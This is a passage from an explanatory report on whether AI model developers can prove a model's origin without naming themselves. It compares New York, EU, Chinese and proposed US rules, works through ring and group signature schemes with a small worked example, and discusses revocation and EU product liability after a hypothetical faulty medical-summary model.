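An anonymous proof of origin would give the firm evidence that the model is authentic without naming the developer. With the form, the firm learns who is supposed to have made the model but doesn't necessarily get a hash to check it against. Without a hash, the firm couldn't tell if a broker had swapped the files for a cheaper model. The developer can also give the firm a signed hash, but the form doesn't require one.

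Developers must give firms their share of the information without being asked, but authorities have to request theirs. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, a customer may therefore know the developer's name before any regulator does.

Leaving the name off the form would do little to keep the developer anonymous. A firm would still learn the maximum input size, one of the settings Xi used to narrow down the candidates for Ox Alpha. It would also learn the base model. If Cursor had supplied Composer 2 to European firms under the code, it would have had to name Kimi K2.5 as its base model from the start.

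### Whether the name is compulsory in the EU

The code is optional. Article 53 lets developers show compliance in other ways, and Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Annex XII sets the legal minimum for what firms must receive. This includes the model's tasks, architecture, licence and training data, but not the developer's name. Article 53 also protects trade secrets in this documentation. A developer that hasn't signed the code can therefore reasonably argue that it may withhold its name from the firm.

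Keeping the developer's name from the public is harder, because Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the training data using the AI Office's template, which has fields for the developer's name and contact details. Open-source developers below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from most of the other paperwork but not from this. As in New York, a developer might publish everything under its usual product name and let a broker sell the model under another. But the documentation the firm receives would describe the same model as the public summary, so an attentive buyer could probably match them.

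Article 16 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to put its name and address on the product or in the accompanying documents. Whether software that summarises patient files is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device. If it does, the provider is usually the hospital software firm, because the firm puts its own name on the finished product. Article 16 doesn't require the firm to tell hospitals whose model the software uses. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

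Issuer hiding by the deployer is therefore easiest to reconcile with European law, because the deployer still knows the developer's name and hides it only from hospitals. Anonymous signing would be much harder to reconcile with the documentation rules.

### China's filing system

China's system is older and stricter. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have required security assessments and filings for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes a list that names each service and the company behind it, with 302 entries at the end of 2024. Services that use a filed model must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

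A filing number shows that a service uses a model on the official list, much like an anonymous proof would. But anyone can look up the number and find the company. A Chinese service that replaced the number with an anonymous proof would break the display rule.

China's list also comes closest to accreditation. A 2024 technical standard for the assessments requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it isn't supposed to answer. Many of these tests concern content the government forbids, so passing them is little evidence of whether a model would summarise a patient's file accurately.

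The Measures cover services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, which could include a hospital with a tool for its own doctors. They also didn't prevent Zhipu from launching Ox Alpha anonymously on an American platform.

### A possible federal law

Federal law could remove New York's list before anyone has built on it. According to DWT, an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and the New York and California laws are likely targets. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

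The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. Their summary, as Ripon Advance reports it, doesn't mention a register.

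The audits could be more useful to a hospital than a list of names and addresses. An auditor who had examined a model could issue a blind certificate like the one described earlier for training runs, which the developer could show to buyers without giving its name. The incident reports would presumably still identify the developer to the government.

The bill may not pass. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

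### The House report and the demand for proof of origin

The strongest political demand for proof of origin comes from the November report on Chinese open-weight models by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China. The committees warn that a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They compare this with Huawei and ZTE equipment in American phone networks. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. If removal is that expensive, it makes sense to check a model's origin before installing it.

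The report makes 12 nonbinding recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of them, including a standard for where companies get their models and an AI bill of materials, which would list the components of an AI product. The committees also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

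A contractor under such a ban would have to show that its product contained no Chinese model. If the model came from an unnamed developer, the contractor could ask for a proof that the developer was on a list of approved companies. This would be safer than a proof that the developer was not on a list of Chinese companies. The bill of materials could then include the proof instead of the developer's name.

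However, the committees worry most about adapted and renamed models, and a signature is least reliable for these. An approved American company could fine-tune Kimi K2.5, sign the result and pass, as long as it didn't declare the base model. Today's anonymous proofs of origin therefore can't fully satisfy the rule most likely to create a market for them.

The committees also want to know more than the models' country of origin. Their inquiry covered the models' data, training and possible distillation from American models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). An anonymous proof that a developer is American would not give them this information.

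The White House is considering a milder measure. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports on a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would be one of them. It was unclear whether the plan was advancing. If it took effect, a company using an unnamed model would have to find out at least whether the developer was Chinese. A proof of origin could show that a model was American without naming its developer. The developer of a Chinese model could stay anonymous only if the company had to disclose the model's country but not its name.

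### Where a proof would fit, law by law

The table covers proofs that hide the developer's name. The first column of answers is for a proof that would replace something buyers or suppliers do today, and the second is for a proof that would add to an existing duty without removing it.

| Law or proposal | What a proof could replace | What it could only supplement | What hiding the name would violate |
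|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | A buyer's own search of the published list | The transparency report and safety framework | The duty to file, and the duty to publish reports on the developer's own website |
| California, in effect | Nothing yet, because the state keeps no list | The same public documents | The duty to publish them |
| EU AI Act, model rules in effect | A firm's unsupported word to hospitals about a model's origin | The documentation for firms, by adding evidence of authenticity | The code, if the firm doesn't get the name, and the duty to publish a training summary that gives it |
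| China, in effect | Nothing for public services | The security assessment | The filing duty and the display of the model's name and number |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Perhaps the developer's name on an audit certificate for buyers | Audits and model cards | Probably the duty to report incidents |
| House recommendations, not binding | The developer's name in a bill of materials, if the standard allowed it | Checks on how a model was trained | Any requirement to name every component |

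No system now in force would let a developer covered by its rules stay permanently anonymous to the regulator. A developer could at most hide its name from its customers, or from their customers, while an authority either has the name or can demand it. A signed letter from the authority would often serve that purpose almost as well as a proof.

Two small changes would make such proofs possible. New York could ask for a public key in its disclosure statement and publish the key with the developer's name. The EU could add firms to the recipients of authenticity evidence, and accept a signed hash that hides the signer when a developer has good reason to withhold its name. Even if no developer used the anonymous option, a published key and a signed hash would let every buyer check that it received the model the developer released.

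## Revocation, tracing and liability when a model causes harm

Suppose that in March 2027 a nurse notices that a summary gives a patient's daily dose of a heart drug as 1.25 milligrams when the file says 0.125. The summary came from an anonymous model that a broker has sold to forty deployers, including the firm that supplies the hospital's software. The proof of origin is valid, so one of the twelve registered developers signed the model. Tests show that the model misplaces a decimal point about once in every 2,000 doses, and one patient is already in intensive care. The broker bought the model through an intermediary and doesn't know who made it, so a court can't get the developer's name from the broker.

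Somebody now has to warn the deployers, demand the developer's records, order a fix, recall the model and compensate the patient. How much of this is possible depends on the kind of signature the developer used.

### The fault under four designs

The registrar and the broker can warn deployers without using the developer's name. Deployers have the model hash, so the registrar can add it to the public list of withdrawn models, and the broker can write to its customers. A recall works the same way if the sales contracts require buyers to stop using any model on the list. However, a deployer that quantized or fine-tuned the model and kept no record of the original hash may not recognize it on the list.

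Records and repairs are harder to get when the developer is unnamed. Investigators will want to know whether the fault came from the training data, whether the developer knew about it, and which of the developer's other models have the same fault. A deployer that has the weights could try to train the fault away, but without the developer's records it would be guessing at the cause.

If a harmful model carries a named signature, the regulator can contact its developer the same day. If it carries an ordinary ring signature, the regulator can write to all twelve developers in the ring, but the one that made the model can deny it as the others do. A regulator with search powers could search every developer's computers, but that would mean investigating eleven innocent companies. It could also try the token-count test that identified Ox Alpha, though a court would probably want more evidence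 before fining anyone.

In a group signature scheme, members sign as the blood-sugar meters in the first section did, but a manager, called the opener, can use a secret key to identify the signer. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced the idea in 1991, and *Foundations of Group Signatures*, by Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, later defined it formally.

Accountable ring signatures, which Xu and Yung proposed in 2004, let the signer choose both the list and the opener. The buyer decides whether it trusts that opener. *Short Accountable Ring Signatures Based on DDH*, by Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues, gives the example of online forums that each act as the opener for their own users' posts. A European hospital could insist on signatures that a European body can open. An opener can split its key among five bodies so that any three of them, but no fewer, can name the developer.

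| Task | Named signature | Ring signature, no opener | Group signature, one opener | Accountable ring signature, three of five bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the deployers | Registrar or broker, using the hash | Registrar or broker, using the hash | Registrar or broker, using the hash | Registrar or broker, using the hash |
| Demand records | Regulator, at once | Nobody, without searching all twelve | Regulator, once the opener has named the developer | Regulator, once three bodies agree |
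| Order a fix | Regulator, at once | Nobody, though the developer may offer one | Regulator, after opening | Regulator, after opening |
| Recall the model | Registrar, using the hash | Registrar, using the hash | Registrar, using the hash | Registrar, using the hash |
| Pay damages | The firm, which can then pursue the developer | The firm, with nobody to pursue | The firm, which can pursue the developer after opening | The firm, which can pursue the developer after opening |

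The table assumes that the regulator and the registrar have the legal power to give these orders. It also leaves out issuer hiding by the deployer. In that case, the deployer already has a signature that names the developer, so the deployer is in effect the opener.

### How a signature can carry an encrypted name

To make a signature that can be opened, the developer encrypts its own public key to the opener and attaches the result. Bootle and colleagues use a slightly rearranged form of ElGamal encryption. The textbook version is easy to follow with small numbers.

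Take *g* = 4 and work modulo 23. The opener picks the secret number *d* = 3 and publishes *D* = 4<sup>3</sup> mod 23 = 18. The developer's private key is 5, so its public key on the register is *y* = 4<sup>5</sup> mod 23 = 12. To encrypt *y*, the developer picks a random *r*, say 6, and sends two numbers:

*u* = *g*<sup>*r*</sup> = 4<sup>6</sup> mod 23 = 2

*v* = *D*<sup>*r*</sup>·*y* = 8 · 12 mod 23 = 4

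The opener computes *u*<sup>*d*</sup> = 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. This equals *D*<sup>*r*</sup>, because both are *g*<sup>*dr*</sup>. The opener then divides *v* = 4 by 8 modulo 23 to get the developer's key, which is 12 because 8 · 12 = 96 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. The opener looks up 12 on the register and finds the developer's name.

The developer picks another *r* for its next model. With *r* = 1, it would send 4 and 9 instead of 2 and 4. In a group of realistic size, nobody without *d* could tell that both pairs hide the same company's identity.

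So far, though, a dishonest developer could encrypt a rival's key, or a random number that leads nowhere. It therefore has to prove in zero knowledge that, for one of the listed keys *y*ᵢ, it knows numbers *k* and *r* that satisfy three equations:

*y*ᵢ = *g*<sup>*k*</sup>, *u* = *g*<sup>*r*</sup> and *v*/*y*ᵢ = *D*<sup>*r*</sup>

The first equation shows that the developer holds the private key for *y*ᵢ, and the other two show that *y*ᵢ is the key the developer encrypted. For a short register, an either-or proof over the list is enough, with the model hash in the challenge as before. Buyers check the proof before they pay, so a developer that encrypts the wrong key can't sell the model. Without this check, investigators would discover the wrong key only after an accident.

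The proof also protects the encryption from tampering. Without it, somebody could multiply *v* by 4, get the opener to decrypt the altered pair (2, 16), and receive 2. Dividing by 4 gives 12, the developer's key. An opener that requires a valid proof first would refuse, because nobody can make one for the altered pair. Bellare and colleagues found that the encryption has to withstand an attacker who sees the results of other openings.

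The opener must also prove that it named the right developer, or it could blame anyone. It shows that the same secret exponent *d* turns 4 into 18 and 2 into 8, where 8 is *v* divided by the accused developer's key. A court can check the proof without learning *d*.

All of this adds little to the size of a signature. The scheme Bootle and colleagues describe needs 28 numbers for a list padded to 16 entries and 33 for a list of 64, or roughly 900 and 1,100 bytes on an ordinary elliptic curve.

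In the definitions by Bellare and colleagues, a single setup procedure generates every member's signing key, so whoever ran it could sign as any developer. Bootle and colleagues instead have members create their own keys. Their definition requires that even if the opener colludes with eleven developers, they can't falsely attribute a model to the twelfth. It also rules out a signature that opens to two different names, even if everyone is corrupt. Otherwise a developer in court could produce a second opening that named someone else.

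### Three keys out of five

Xu and Yung already planned for several openers who decrypt together. They relied on tamper-resistant smart cards to ensure that each signature contained a trace of its signer. Bootle and colleagues use the proof above instead. Their scheme has one opener, but they say their definitions would be easy to extend to several.

The usual way to split a key is to hide it in a curve. Exponents in the toy example repeat after 11 steps, so the arithmetic for the key is modulo 11. Whoever sets up the system picks a random quadratic that equals 3, the secret key, at *x* = 0:

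*f*(*x*) = 3 + 2*x* + 2*x*<sup>2</sup> mod 11

The five bodies receive *f*(1) to *f*(5), which are 7, 4, 5, 10 and 8. Three points determine a quadratic, but two bodies together know nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a quadratic that passes through both of their points.

To open the developer's signature, the first three bodies raise *u* = 2 to the power of their shares. This gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 13, 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 and 2<sup>5</sup> = 9, all modulo 23. Any quadratic satisfies *f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3), so they combine their results with the same multipliers as exponents:

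13<sup>3</sup> · 9 / 16<sup>3</sup> mod 23 = 8

That is the same number the single opener computed, so dividing *v* by it again gives 12. The bodies never reassemble the key, so opening this signature together doesn't enable any one of them to open the next one alone.

The five might be the registrar, a health regulator, a court, a body chosen by the developers and a patients' ombudsman. Suppose each has a 5% chance of having its share stolen within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that thieves get at least three shares is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single opener. Splitting also helps if bodies close down or lose their shares. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, at least three are still available 99.1% of the time. But the thefts wouldn't be independent if all five used the same software, and a government that can give orders to three of the bodies can open whatever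 it likes.

### Whether to have an opener at all

The argument against an opener is that somebody will eventually use it for something other than investigating accidents. A company that suspects an anonymous rival of infringing its patent would ask a court for the name, and a prosecutor or an intelligence agency might do the same. A single opener could also identify the developer behind every model on the first day without anyone knowing, because decryption leaves no trace. Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations of Fully Dynamic Group Signatures*, mention a hypothetical case in which an organisation's new leadership controls the opener, and leadership changes at regulators too.

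Theft of an opening key is worse than misuse in one respect, because it exposes every developer that ever used the key, and a new key protects only later models. Breaking the encryption would do the same damage, as discussed in the section on accumulators.

But without an opener, a careless developer has much less to lose. Suppose the misplaced decimal points cost the industry €120 million in lost sales. If buyers know who made the model, its developer bears most of that loss. If they can only blame the twelve equally, the developer loses €10 million and the eleven others lose €110 million between them. Careful developers would pay for the mistakes of careless ones and couldn't earn a better reputation by being careful. Bellare and colleagues describe opening as a deterrent for this reason, and they want it to work even against a group of members who have stolen the opening key.

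The case for an opener seems much stronger for models that summarise patient files, provided that no single body can open a signature alone. A two-week preview that nobody may use on patients could do without one. In some group signature schemes, the opener needs a separate key for each signed message, issued by a second authority. A safety agency could release the key for a faulty model's hash, and the opener could then identify the developer of that model but not of any other.

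### Withdrawing a model, a key or a developer

The registrar can respond to the fault by withdrawing the model, replacing the developer's key or striking the developer off the register.

| What the registrar withdraws | What stops working | What outsiders learn about the developer | What happens to earlier proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's hash | That model, at every deployer that checks the list | Nothing | The proof remains valid, but the model is on the withdrawn list |
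| A key | New proofs with that key | Possibly its name, if it renews its proofs on its own schedule | If a thief had the key, every anonymous proof against the old register is suspect |
| The developer | All its models, including sound ones, when their proofs come up for renewal | Its name, for every model that fails to renew | They remain valid for the register as it stood when the developer signed |

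Withdrawing the model does the least collateral damage and doesn't require the developer's name, but it doesn't punish the developer. The developer could change one weight and sign the faulty model again under a new hash. Only removing the developer from the register would prevent that, and with a plain ring signature the registrar wouldn't know which developer to remove.

Removing a developer from the register can reveal which model it made. Suppose all anonymous models need new proofs every quarter, and the registrar removes developer 7 in May. On 1 July, 30 models have new proofs and one doesn't. Anyone who compares the register from before and after the removal can tell that developer 7 made that model. Acar and Nguyen describe the same test for a blacklist in *Revocation for Delegatable Anonymous Credentials*. If an anonymous user can prove that they aren't listed, but can no longer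 do so once a particular name is added, that name is theirs.

This hardly matters if the registrar removes developer 7 because of the decimal points, since the hospitals ought to know the name by then. But Acar and Nguyen list many other reasons to revoke a credential, including disputes, mistakes and changes of identity. If developer 7 had only filed its paperwork late, the forty deployers would learn the name of a supplier whose model had nothing wrong with it. A dishonest registrar could also remove a developer for a day to see which models failed.

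If developers let five models lapse every quarter for ordinary commercial reasons, a sixth that had been revoked would be less conspicuous. That wouldn't hide the revocation of a model that forty hospital suppliers still depend on, because all forty would ask why it had lapsed. A fine would be a better way than revocation to penalise late paperwork without exposing anyone.

A signer can also be revoked without telling the other signers anything. In *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation*, Boneh and Shacham send revocation notices only to verifiers. In schemes of this kind, the notice contains a token that lets verifiers recognize the revoked member's signatures. Camenisch and colleagues reject the approach for large populations because each check takes longer as the list of tokens grows, but with twelve developers each check would take milliseconds. The token exposes all of the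 revoked developer's models at once, including old ones. That would be useful if the decimal fault came from training data that several of the developer's models shared, but excessive otherwise.

### Signatures from before a removal

A proof made in March still verifies against the March register after the registrar removes the developer in May. Bootle and colleagues, in their 2016 paper, consider it vital that old signatures remain valid. That is right for evidence, because a hospital may need to show in 2030 that it bought a registered developer's model in 2027. But a deployer that checks the proof only once, when it buys the model, will never learn of the removal. It should keep the old proof and ask for a fresh one every quarter, even though the fresh proofs cause the leak.

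Old versions of the register can also allow backdating. Bootle and colleagues found that in some group signature schemes with revocation lists, a new member can sign as if it had belonged to the group earlier. These schemes check only that the signer wasn't on the revocation list at the time, and someone who hadn't yet joined wouldn't have been on it. Three published schemes had this weakness, although their designers had never claimed to prevent it. Under such a scheme, a company that sold an unregistered model in March could join the register in June, after the model had caused an accident, and produce a proof dated March.

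An accumulator or a published list of keys blocks this, because the March version doesn't contain the newcomer's key. Neither stops developer 7 from using the March register to sign a new model in July, after it has been removed from the register. To prevent that, the registrar could log each proof publicly when the developer makes it, and buyers could reject any proof logged after the date of the register version it uses.

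### Who pays under European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December covered by neither this directive nor the 1985 one it replaces. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025), published in May 2026, corrected the date. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

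A model that entered service before then stays under the old rules. But the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification was only a software update. A substantial update in 2027 would therefore bring an older product under the new rules.

The preamble says that software is a product whether it runs on the buyer's machine or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. In the hospital case, the software firm is the manufacturer because it developed the product and sells it under its own name. It is liable for defective components it built into the product, and the anonymous model probably counts as a component. The patient can therefore sue the firm without knowing who made the model. The hospital can't claim its own losses under the directive,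 which compensates only individuals.

The developer is also liable, as the manufacturer of the component, and the patient could sue either company for the full amount. If the firm pays, it may try to recover the money from the developer under national law. With an ordinary ring signature, it would have nobody to sue, because the directive doesn't let it recover the money from the twelve developers jointly. A firm that buys a model from an unnamed developer therefore takes on the developer's share of the risk and should expect a lower price in return. It can't pass that risk on to the patient by contract, because the directive forbids terms that limit liability towards the injured person.

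A supplier that can't name the manufacturer faces a stricter rule. Suppose a hospital runs the model itself, with no software firm in between, and the patient argues that the model is the defective product. If the patient can't identify a liable company based in the EU, they can ask the broker to name one, or to name whoever supplied the broker. A broker that does neither within one month becomes liable itself. A proof that the maker is one of twelve developers wouldn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't identify which one. In the scenario, the broker can avoid liability by naming the intermediary, which then faces the same request, and so on until the request reaches whoever agreed to keep the developer's name secret.

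Naming an American or Chinese developer wouldn't satisfy the rule, which requires a company established in the EU. A European broker that was the first to sell a foreign model in the EU may also count as its importer, and importers are liable even when the manufacturer is known. A broker that puts its own brand on the model may count as the manufacturer. Brokers that sell unnamed models should at least insist on a contract that lets them disclose the name when a patient asks. If the name is encrypted to five bodies, three of them have to respond within the same month.

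The rules on evidence also work against a firm that doesn't know its supplier. Once a patient has made a plausible claim, the court can order the firm to disclose what it has, and if the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The firm can't hand over training records it never had. But where technical complexity makes the case excessively hard to prove, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely for the court to presume one. The firm then has to rebut that presumption, and the records that might help it do so belong to a company it can't find.

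Software updates create a similar problem. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from missing safety updates within its control. If the firm can still update its product but can't get a repaired model from the developer, it could be liable for a fault it can't fix.

Anonymity doesn't clearly benefit the developer either. A patient has three years to sue, starting only once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company that can be held liable. If the model reached the market in January 2027 and the opener named the developer in 2033, the patient could sue until 2036, long after a claim against a developer named in 2027 would have expired. The right to sue generally ends ten years after the product's launch, or 25 years for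 injuries that take a long time to appear.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is still liable for it. A firm that uses a free model from an unnamed hobbyist therefore has no claim against anyone under the directive, even if the model's signature is valid.

In the European Union, courts must consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, but the recall doesn't create a presumption that it was. Developers and registrars can therefore withdraw a doubtful model early without automatically becoming liable for damages.

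### Bonds, pseudonyms and mailboxes

An insurance bond could compensate the patient without revealing the developer's name. Each of the twelve developers might deposit €5 million with an insurer before the registrar lets it sign anonymously. If the decimal-point errors cause €30 million of harm, the €60 million pool covers it. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes like this for victims who can't recover from any liable company, preferably without public money, but it doesn't require them to and doesn't mention anonymous developers.

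A shared pool weakens deterrence as shared blame does, because the careless developer pays only a twelfth of the damages. An individual bond would avoid this, and the developer could prove in zero knowledge that its bond was at least €5 million, much as Alice proves her age. But the insurer would want to know the developer's identity before setting a price, and would need to know it to draw on the right bond after a claim. The insurer would then be an opener with a commercial interest in identifying the developer.

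Pseudonyms could give anonymous developers back some reputation. Slamanig points out that designers can deliberately let a user's actions be linked under a pseudonym. For models, each developer could compute a tag from its private key and a fixed public number, then attach it to everything it signs. Unlike the earlier tags for detecting stolen keys, this one would be the same on every model. Buyers would see that the company behind the faulty model had sold five others in three years without a recall, or that this was its third recall. When a developer changed its key, the registrar would have to carry the tag over, or the developer could escape a bad record.

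The tag links all six models, so anyone who recognizes the tokenizer of one also learns who made the other five. With twelve developers, a regulator could also identify the owner by elimination, as the comparison with EPID showed. Developers who accept a permanent pseudonym therefore accept nearly the same risk of being identified as they would with an opener, but without the safeguard that three bodies must agree.

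A mailbox would at least let the firm report the fault. The developer could include a public encryption key in the data it signs with the model. Deployers would encrypt their reports with that key and post them on a public board. The developer would download the whole board, so that nobody could see which messages it wanted, and use an anonymity network such as Tor to hide its internet address. Slamanig warns that using such networks well requires care. To send a repair, the developer would sign the new version with the same pseudonym, so the forty deployers would know it came from the original maker and not a saboteur.

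A developer could leave messages in its mailbox unanswered, and deployers couldn't tell whether it was ignoring them or had gone out of business. To give even an anonymous developer a reason to read its messages, the registrar could withdraw any model whose developer left a report of serious harm unanswered for three days.
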